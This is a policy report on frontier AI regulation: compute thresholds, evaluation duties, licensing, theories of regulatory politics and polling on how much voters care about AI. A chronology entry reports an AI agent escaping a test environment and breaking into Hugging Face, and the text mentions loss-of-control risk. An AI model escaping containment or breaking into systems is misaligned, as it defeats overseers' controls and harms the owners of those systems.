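# How frontier AI rules are made: compute thresholds, evaluation requirements, licensing and public attention

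## What is decided when governments write rules for the most capable AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, executive orders, codes and agreements through which governments supervise the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising medical papers, because its developer trained it on a very broad range of data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The frontier moves quickly, and the six examples below have all since fallen behind it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose examples date from March 2025, listed OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3 among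 others.

Koessler and colleagues describe the dangers that worry governments: AI systems that help criminals attack computer networks or help terrorists obtain biological weapons and, more speculatively, systems that escape human control. They argue that much of this risk could stem from a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model. Rules for frontier AI try to influence those decisions.

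Three instruments dominate the debate. A compute threshold applies a rule to a model or its developer once training has used more than a set amount of computation. An evaluation requirement is a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or failures. Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model until an authority approves. Whichever of these a legislator favours, someone must still decide what to measure, where to set the limit, who does the testing, who may refuse approval, and who can alter the rule once the technology has changed.

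### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For large language models, engineers commonly estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is a rough count of the work per parameter per token: about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program computes how to correct it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

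6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the usual American threshold is 10^26, so this model falls under the heavier European duties but below the American threshold. With the same 400 billion parameters, it would reach the American threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens and would stay under the European one only if training stopped at about 4 trillion. The total also depends on the model's design. A "sparse" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those count toward the total. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were active at a time, the total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

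The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a practical reason for measuring compute, even though compute is not itself the concern. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Bommasani and colleagues list four possible bases for a rule, which are the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (including compute), the model's own test results, and its impact (for instance, the number of users). A company can estimate compute before training begins, but it has test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. This timing matters because a duty about how to handle training data is hard to impose on a company that learns a year later that the duty applied.

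Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues point out that better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute, that developers now use more compute when the model is answering questions, and that training compute doesn't measure how widely people use the model. They and Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

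Legislators have often combined measures. California's frontier law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Three months before the governor signed the law, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic company-level measures because small firms can build influential models. The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also puts lighter requirements on a small company with a dangerous model.

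The level of a compute threshold determines how many models a regulator must watch. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers don't publish compute figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed the American threshold of 10^26. If the thresholds stay fixed, regulators will have more models to watch each year.

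It therefore matters who can change which models and developers a rule covers. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. A draft of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general propose ways of dealing with smaller developers, though only the legislature could have brought them under the law. That clause was removed before the bill passed. It also matters who calculates the compute, which is usually the developer. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance".

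### Evaluation requirements

An evaluation requirement must specify which risks to test for. According to CSIS, all the American state bills it compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The EU's Code of Practice, a document that helps companies comply with the AI Act, also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

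Governments also decide what level of result counts as bad. Koessler and colleagues contrast capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do in tests, with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, but think estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by the capability thresholds.

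The most disputed question has been who should test the models. The EU's AI Act allows developers to evaluate their own models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators unless a similar model has already proved safe or the company cannot find qualified people. In July 2025, California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final text. A similar clause was dropped from New York's RAISE Act, while Illinois kept its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the EU code's group on technical risk mitigation, says companies should not "grade their own homework". The industry replied that the code's clause on outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act.

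Governments can also test models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Unlike the AI Act's public threshold of 10^25, this one is hidden from anyone without security clearance.

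### Licensing

When rules require testing, what a developer must do after a bad result depends on the rest of the rules. It may only have to publish the result, or add safeguards of its own choosing. Under licensing, the developer needs an official's approval before it can release the model. If the official only has the power to block a release, the developer can go ahead unless the official acts.

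*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department but differ widely in their details. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

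Governments must also decide at what point the rules apply to a model. If a company needs a licence only to release a model, it can still use the model internally without one, and the model may already be writing code and designing its successors. Under the SAFE draft, the evaluators therefore test a model before internal use as well as before release.

Under de facto licensing, developers wait for official consent even though no law requires it. Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Yet Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

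### Where the rules are made

Statutes are the easiest rules to trace because legislatures publish bills, amendments and votes. Anyone can use these records to see that the auditor clause was added to SB 53 and later removed. It is much harder to find out what company lobbyists told legislators between those changes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center regards the three laws as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions.

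An executive order needs no vote. Officials draft it in private, though its text is public, and the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which introduced the 10^26 figure, on his first day back in office. He signed the June 2026 order with no livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

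Agency decisions vary more than any other kind in how open they are. In 2025, the European Commission consulted the public for a month on its guidelines for general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, and therefore subject to basic duties, from about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission changed the threshold after the consultation because its earlier examples had included research models from universities and non-profits. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The US Commerce Department was less open when it began collecting safety information under Biden's order. A spokesperson would not tell reporters which companies had to comply, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024).

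Codes drafted with industry specify what a statute leaves vague. The AI Act names duties such as "model evaluation" in a few words, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies and civil society groups took part. Companies choose whether to sign. The text is public, though most of its readers are probably people who work on the subject.

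Voluntary agreements can be announced with great publicity while their rules remain obscure. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. They promised internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside audits and a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it provides for no common auditor or test method and leaves the companies to work out standards in meetings among themselves. Similarly, in July the White House sent the leading laboratories a draft of the standards under the June order for comment, but the public still had no version to read by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues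 (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Salience and technical complexity

Salience is how much an issue matters to the public at a given time. Researchers measure it using polls, media coverage or votes. Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge, of a kind most citizens and politicians lack, is needed to decide an issue. The political scientist William Gormley used these two properties to predict who takes part in regulation.

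Many of the questions in this field are complex. Even the CSIS comparison defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed, whereas the laws count total operations. Whether the computation used to generate training text should count towards a threshold is a question for engineers and a few lawyers. Other questions are simpler, and most voters could already say whether an official should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

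Salience needs a similar division, between attention to AI in general and attention to a particular rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is high salience, but it covers people angry about a nearby data center as well as people afraid of losing control of machines, and it doesn't show how many had heard of a compute threshold. Better signs of attention to a rule are news stories about it, poll questions that describe it, and replies to consultations. When the California working group put its draft report online for comment in March 2025, it received a little over 60 submissions, the great majority from academia, business and advocacy groups. The comparison is loose because a policy report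 is not a bill, but 60 replies in a state of some 39 million people suggests how small the audience for the details can be.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting line at 10^26 FLOP.
- **November 2023:** Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- **29 January 2024:** The White House announces that developers have begun reporting to the Commerce Department.
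- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk.
- **13 June 2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **17 June 2025:** The California working group publishes its final report.
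- **10 July 2025:** Independent experts submit the EU Code of Practice; the Commission's guidelines follow on 18 July.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, and Trump signs an order against "onerous" state AI laws.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software flaws by itself.
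- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release access to frontier models.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, recounts.
- **12 June 2026:** The US government bars non-citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a restriction it lifts some weeks later.
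- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI admits that one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the first version of the FRONTIER Act.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy.
- **By late October 2026:** Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier law.
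- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- **3 December 2026:** The Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.
- **Week of 4 December 2026:** The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act join a revised FRONTIER Act in Congress.

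## What do theories of regulatory politics predict for technical issues?

Specialists settle some regulations without press coverage, while others provoke a public fight. In *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (*Polity*, 1986), Gormley argued that regulatory politics varies systematically with an issue's salience and complexity. An issue network is the loose group of people, inside and outside government, who take part in deciding an issue.

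### Gormley's four patterns

Salience and complexity can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Gormley named them after places where people make decisions.

| Pattern | Salience | Complexity | Who takes part | How they choose | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | High | High | Elected politicians, senior officials, professional experts | Political aims, checked against expert judgement | Impossible orders, or moral choices passed off as technical ones |
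| Hearing room | High | Low | Elected politicians, citizen groups, journalists | Public approval | Popular rules that work badly |
| Board room | Low | High | Business specialists, senior officials | Technical and commercial workability | Regulatory capture |
| Street-level | Low | Low | Junior officials and the people they regulate | Routine and convenience | Favouritism and neglect |

According to Gormley, each pattern has its own participants, criteria for choice and pathologies. The table arranges the patterns and lists the participants as political scientists usually do when applying the scheme. The last two columns are inferences from who takes part, not Gormley's wording.

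The approval of new medicines is an example of operating room politics. Many people care whether a drug is safe, but few can judge a clinical trial. A legislature can demand safer drugs, but it needs specialists to say what dose is safe. The process goes wrong when politicians order something that the specialists cannot deliver, or when specialists decide how many deaths a useful drug may cause as if that were purely a medical question.

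A ban on smoking in restaurants is an example of "hearing room" politics. Anyone can have an informed opinion on it, so citizen groups testify, reporters attend, and politicians consider the next election when they vote.

Rules on how much of its own money a bank must hold against each kind of loan are usually board room politics. Few voters have a view on them, but banks employ many people who do. The danger is capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) retells the classic case, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington described in 1952. Farmers who shipped their crops by rail had once shaped the freight rate decisions of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads. In the early twentieth century the farmers lost political power and the public lost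 interest in railroad regulation, so the commission turned to the railroads for support. A 1920 law then directed it to enforce minimum rates that would keep the railroads profitable.

Licensing barbers and taxi drivers is an example of street-level politics. The licences are easy to understand, but few people follow how officials grant them. Eisner and colleagues point out that licensing in such simple trades often keeps newcomers out and lets established businesses charge more. Little in frontier AI regulation fits this pattern, except perhaps the checking of routine filings.

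An issue can move from one pattern to another. After a bank collapses, voters may start to care about bank capital, and the bankers and officials who used to settle it between them now have to deal with politicians. Salience can change in days, much faster than complexity usually does. For frontier AI, the most important move is therefore from board room to operating room, in which an issue becomes salient but stays complex.

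An issue's complexity depends partly on how people talk about it. Cizmar, in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, argues that no issue is easy by nature and that political debate makes some issues easy, within limits. Yoshua Bengio's remark that AI companies should not grade their own homework, for example, replaces a hard question about test design with an easy one about trust. *The Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006) examined a random sample of policy fights in Washington and found that most were remarkably simple, with one side seeking change and another defending the status quo, even though the policies were complex. A voter can join such a fight without understanding the policy. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, so complexity may keep the public out of drafting the rules even when voters can join the debate.

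### Who wins

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that who gets the rules they want depends mainly on salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted because voters ignored the subject. Politicians gain no votes by mastering an issue that nobody follows, so they tend to defer to managers, who know it well. Managers also sit on the informal working groups that draft proposals, and journalists depend on them for explanations. When voters start to care, as they do about executive pay, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and managers' expertise gives them less influence.

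In Gormley's operating room, experts are still needed when the public is watching, whereas Culpepper expects business to lose much of its advantage then, however technical the subject. Both could be right if the experts were independent of the companies. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, so when a government follows their advice, it is hard to tell whether it has deferred to expertise or to industry. Politicians can also choose among experts. Posner and Conlan observe in *The Politics of Expertise* that vulnerable political leaders take up expert ideas when those ideas suit the leaders' coalitions and beliefs.

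James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), looked instead at who pays for a rule and who benefits from it. People organise when they stand to gain or lose a lot, and mostly don't bother when the stakes for each of them are small. Wilson's four cases are these:

- **Client politics:** a small group benefits and everybody pays a little. The group lobbies and usually wins.
- **Entrepreneurial politics:** everybody benefits a little and a small group pays. The group resists, so the rule needs an energetic champion, such as Ralph Nader in the case of car safety.
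- **Interest group politics:** one organised group gains at the expense of another, and they fight or bargain.
- **Majoritarian politics:** costs and benefits both fall on nearly everyone, and the outcome depends on broad public opinion.

A duty to pay for outside testing of AI models looks like entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would pay for safety that benefits everyone. Licensing is harder to classify, because if it shut out small competitors, the largest developers could gain from it and it would start to look like client politics. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that barriers to entry are the most important thing firms seek from regulation. In Eisner and colleagues' summary, Stigler reasoned that voters have little incentive to hold their representatives to account, because the costs to the public are spread thinly and information is scarce. Sam Peltzman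 later added that an industry that takes too much provokes public opposition it can't easily overcome.

Eisner and colleagues doubt that these economic theories, or capture theory, explain much of modern regulation. They distinguish economic regulation, which controls prices and entry in a single industry, from social regulation, which protects workers, consumers and the environment across the economy. Social regulation imposes large costs on firms, and advocacy groups have many chances to block decisions or go to court. Eisner and colleagues see little evidence of capture in social regulation. They expect firms to attack the regulator's independence, drag out appeals and make officials justify their decisions in market terms.

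Frontier AI rules aim to protect the public from dangerous products, as social regulation typically does, but they apply to a few firms in one industry, as the railroad rules did. A regulator that deals with the same five or six companies every week, and needs their staff to explain the technology, is more vulnerable to capture than one that supervises every workplace in the country.

E. E. Schattschneider's 1960 theory concerns how many people join a conflict. When only a few organised groups are involved, the outcome is easy to predict, so the losing side has a reason to draw in the public. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, argues that this makes it impossible to know which interest group will win, because nobody knows which parts of the public will respond or how. Culpepper thinks public attention weakens business.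 On Schattschneider's account, attention makes the outcome less predictable, and business could still win if it persuades the newly involved public that a rule would eliminate their jobs or give China an advantage.

### What happens as attention rises and falls

Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in a 1972 article on environmental policy, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and many people believe that society can solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and some find that they benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue draws their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes set up when interest was high still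 have effects.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course, most likely those that do not harm most people directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. Frontier AI probably met most of these conditions in 2023. It will meet fewer if many voters come to blame AI for lost jobs or higher electricity bills.

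Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy often stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly. It stays the same while a small community of officials, legislators and firms controls a subject and shares a favourable view of it, and outsiders leave it alone. American nuclear power worked like this in the 1950s, when most coverage presented it as progress. Opponents later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to courts, state governments and congressional committees that the industry's allies did not control. Baumgartner and Jones called this search for friendlier decision-makers venue shopping. Each success brought more attention, which made further successes easier, until the old arrangement collapsed.

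Both theories link big changes to bursts of attention. Downs thinks a burst is often wasted because people lose interest before anyone has solved the problem, while Baumgartner and Jones think it can replace one stable arrangement with another that lasts for decades. Marver Bernstein was gloomier, writing in 1955 that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. As Eisner and colleagues summarise it, a young commission is energetic, a mature one worries about the health of the industry it regulates, and an old one tries only to keep things as they are. Bernstein's commissions were mostly economic regulators, so the objection to capture theory applies to his account too.

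### Tests outside AI

The earliest of the main tests predates the four-pattern scheme. In *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) studied 51 American public utility commissions, which set prices for services such as electricity and telephones, to find out when consumer advocates had any effect. Gormley distinguished grass-roots advocates, who belonged to citizen groups, from proxy advocates, who were state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel. Gormley expected grass-roots advocates to succeed when an issue was technically simple, and proxy advocates to succeed when consumers did not want conflicting things.

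Statistical analysis of four issue areas confirmed both expectations, as did case studies based on 284 interviews with advocates, company executives and regulators in 12 states. Gormley concluded that scholars should stop assuming that every regulatory issue is complex, because issues within the same field differ a great deal.

The study supports the idea that complexity shuts out ordinary citizens. It did not measure salience, so it can't confirm the other half of the typology. It also suggests that industry need not be the only influence on a regulator when an issue is complex. An official with a budget and a technical staff can represent the public where a citizen group would struggle, at least while the public is fairly united. In AI, a state attorney general or a well-funded safety organisation might do the same.

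Later work on telephones was less encouraging. Gormley, in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations*, reports that Paul Teske found no evidence that citizen groups were effective in telecommunications cases in the 1980s, possibly because the data were limited. Teske did find that the officials were effective in some areas. Gormley interprets both studies as showing that commissioners pick and choose among the arguments public advocates bring them.

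In *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies*, Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003) tested both halves of the scheme. They studied when politicians try to control an agency, whereas most earlier researchers had studied whether such attempts succeed. They concluded that salience and complexity help to predict elected officials' willingness to use legislation to direct four federal regulatory agencies between 1949 and 1996. This is close to the evidence needed to support Gormley's typology, because it concerns who gets involved in a regulatory question. One weakness is the measure of salience, which Lavertu says came from newspapers, because editors may cover subjects that their readers ignore.

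Lavertu describes a near-consensus among political scientists that elected politicians intervene more in administration when an issue matters. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) examined policy on seven prominent health and immigration issues in the American states. It found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with public opinion when a larger majority favoured one side. *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates* (2015) used both of Gormley's dimensions to study why some states resisted four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act and the REAL ID Act. It found that resistance depended on the characteristics of a state's citizens, elected officials and specialised interest groups.

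Canes-Wrone and de Marchi (2002) argue in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success* that a popular president can sway Congress only on issues that are both salient and complex, meaning that voters care about them but have no firm opinion. After the Gulf War in 1991, 89% of Americans approved of President George H. W. Bush, yet most members of the House voted against his crime bill. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi think his popularity did not sway the House because voters already had firm opinions about crime.

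To test this, they collected 208 House votes from 1989 to 2000 on which the president had taken a position. They measured salience by counting articles about each bill in 36 newspapers. They treated bills on regulatory subjects, such as finance, energy and the environment, as complex, and bills on social subjects, such as abortion and gun control, as simple. Surveys supported this division. People said they knew less about the regulatory subjects, and their opinions on them were less stable.

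Across all 208 votes, a president's popularity had no detectable effect on the chance of winning. Among the 67 votes that were both complex and highly salient, a ten-point gain in approval raised that chance by 16%. In a second analysis, which used all the votes and measured salience on a finer scale, popularity helped only when a vote was both complex and salient.

Operating room politics therefore seems to give presidents an unusual opportunity, because voters are paying attention and can still change their minds. However, the study covered only two presidents, Bush and Bill Clinton, and counted every regulatory bill as complex regardless of its content. It also measured only whether bills passed, not who wrote the details. For AI, the study implies that a popular president could influence Congress on frontier models when the public is paying attention, but that the same attention would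 do little to help an unpopular president.

Lavertu's work is the hardest to reconcile with the typology. It concerns whether Congress leaves more or less to agencies when the public cares about a subject. One old theory predicts more, because legislators avoid blame by writing vague laws on controversial subjects and letting officials make the difficult decisions. Terry Moe's account predicts less, because organised groups look far ahead, and a group that fears future interference will want its gains written into the statute, where they are hard to change.

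In a draft paper, Lavertu studied 247 major federal laws that Congress enacted from 1947 to 1992. Other researchers had calculated what share of each law's provisions gave policymaking authority to the executive branch. Lavertu sorted 19 policy subjects by how much public attention they typically received, using decades of Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the nation's most important problem. The share of provisions that delegated authority was 36% on low-attention subjects and 25% on high-attention ones. Divided government and close House votes, two popular explanations for delegation, had no discernible effect once Lavertu accounted for attention. The published version, *For fear of popular politics?* (Lavertu 2015), also reports less delegation on high-attention subjects, but with a larger gap of 48% fewer delegating provisions, where the draft's percentages imply about a third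 fewer.

If salient subjects get more detailed statutes, politicians may not leave the details to experts. Lavertu did not measure complexity, so part of the gap could exist because some high-attention subjects involve simple questions. But macroeconomics is complex and had one of the highest levels of attention, and its laws delegated authority in only 7% of their provisions on average.

The attention a subject typically received over the decades predicted detailed laws, while attention in the year of enactment added little to the prediction. Further analysis suggested a link to attention after a law passed, which legislators and lobbyists may have foreseen. Lavertu treats this link as tentative because the data don't show what anyone expected at the time.

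The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, shows what can happen when people expect public attention to fade. One financial lobbyist estimated that the law settled no more than 25% of the details. A consumer lobbyist worried that public outrage, the consumer side's natural advantage, would diminish once the work moved to the agencies. The Consumer Bankers Association had stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the rule-writing. Voters cared about punishing Wall Street, and the specialists could expect to have the rule-writing largely to themselves. The same could happen with an AI law that leaves its thresholds and test methods to an agency, if voters stop paying attention after it passes. Lavertu's results suggest that legislators will put more of the detail in the statute if voters seem likely to keep paying attention.

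These studies show that salience and complexity are related to who intervenes, how much Congress delegates and when popularity helps a president. None of them traced a single technical clause from first draft to final text, so they provide much weaker evidence about who chose a particular number, such as a compute threshold.

### Predictions for frontier AI

A fair test of Gormley's theory must measure salience and complexity independently of the outcome. Salience should mean attention to the rule itself, not to AI in general. Complexity should mean the knowledge needed to decide a question, and researchers should judge it before they look at who took part. Otherwise every question that experts decided would look complex, and no case could count against the theory.

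1. When a rule is complex and few voters know about it, company specialists, officials and outside experts write its details. This comes from Gormley's board room. A compute threshold that legislators or citizen groups set over the specialists' objections, with hardly any press coverage, would contradict it.

2. Companies get more of what they ask for on complex rules that the public ignores than on equally complex rules that the public follows. This is Culpepper's theory applied to AI. It fails if developers lose obscure clauses about as often as famous ones, or if they do best when the public is watching. The second result would suit Schattschneider, who thought a larger audience could help either side.

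3. When salience rises and complexity stays high, elected politicians set the aims and leave the details to experts. Gormley's operating room implies this, and Lavertu's results give a reason to doubt it. The contrary case would be a law, passed while the public was paying close attention, in which politicians themselves fixed the test methods and pass marks.

4. When the public is watching, politicians and citizen groups have more influence over a law's simple questions than over its complex ones. They might decide whether an official can block a release, for example, while engineers decide how to count compute. If the same few specialists settled both questions, or if a citizen campaign rewrote the counting method, the prediction would be wrong.

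5. Binding rules that impose heavy costs on the leading developers pass soon after a jump in attention, and a particular politician or campaigner has championed them. Baumgartner and Jones supply the timing and Wilson the champion. Costly rules that built up through small amendments in quiet years, with no one in particular behind them, would count against both.

6. After attention falls, the rules remain in force, but regulators and legislators gradually loosen them in the industry's favour. Downs expected institutions to outlive the excitement that created them, and Bernstein expected regulators to grow closer to their industries. Repeal soon after the public lost interest would go against Downs, and a regulator that tightened its rules in a quiet period would go against Bernstein. The railroad commission took decades to change sides, so a few years of AI regulation can give only early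 signs.

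## How much do voters care about AI, and what makes attention rise and fall?

In autumn 2026, surveys put the share of Americans who cared about AI at 1%, 44% or 56%, depending on who asked and how. Gormley's typology classifies issues as high or low in salience, and these figures could support either classification for AI.

### What each measure counts

Each month Gallup phones American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. There is no category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which never rose above 1% between March and September 2026 (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). It was also no higher than 1% in the four months before March, according to figures Gallup (2026) released in May.

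Answers to this question show people's top concern but not the others that matter to them. Concern about AI can also be recorded under another issue. Someone who expects AI to take their job may say "unemployment", and someone angry about a data center may say "pollution". Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters a similar open question in February. Climate and the Jeffrey Epstein case each had a category, with 1% and 2% of answers respectively. AI had no category, so any mentions of it were counted in broader categories or in the 6% marked "other".

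Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list, which reminds people of issues they might not have thought of. Even so, only 1% chose AI and another 3% put it second, compared with 29% and 17% for cost of living.

Voters can call every issue important when they rate issues separately, but ranking makes them choose. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters rated AI "very important" to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In an October poll by the news organisation AP and the research centre NORC, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to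 focus on costs and Iran*.

AI's position relative to some older issues is fairly consistent across these methods. Voters in Pew's survey rated it about as important as abortion (46%), guns (45%) and climate policy (41%). In Puck's poll, it fell between abortion and climate when first and second choices were combined. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research had AI ahead of all three in the spring. Those three issues have shaped American campaigns for decades, so AI ranks high for a new issue, though far behind the economy.

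YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* notes that until June 2025 its respondents first rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important. Since then they have chosen from the whole list, so a rise or fall in the results across that date may reflect the new format and not any change in opinion.

News coverage is an imperfect measure of public attention, because readers may ignore what editors publish. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks the press covers. They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but could retrieve only 31,252 of 178,172 because many were no longer online or were behind paywalls. They used a language model to pick out the 20,935 articles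 that described an effect of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort them into types of risk.

Outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks most overall, though Israeli and Indian outlets covered them much less. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered these risks most, while right-leaning outlets focused most on misuse by malicious people. Americans who read a lot about AI may therefore worry about different risks, depending on which outlets they read. The free articles in the sample may differ from those that subscribers read.

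Parliamentary speech shows what politicians think is worth raising in public. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and searched them, in many languages, for words about AI, automation and related technologies. Speeches containing such words made up 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The search was deliberately broad, so some of these speeches were only loosely about AI. The study covers full sittings of lower or single chambers, so it leaves out committees, where legislators do much of their detailed work.

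Counting bills is another way to measure politicians' interest, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills never reach a vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists well over a dozen federal proposals and frameworks, from data center taxes to a ban on superintelligence. A simple count gives a bill with 11 co-sponsors the same weight as one introduced for publicity.

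Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for midterm voters. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April 2026 which three issues would matter most to those voters, 6% included AI or data centers and 93% included inflation.

The table keeps the different questions apart. Only figures from the same question are comparable over time.

| Date | Group | What the measure counts | AI | Leading issue |
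|---|---|---|---|---|
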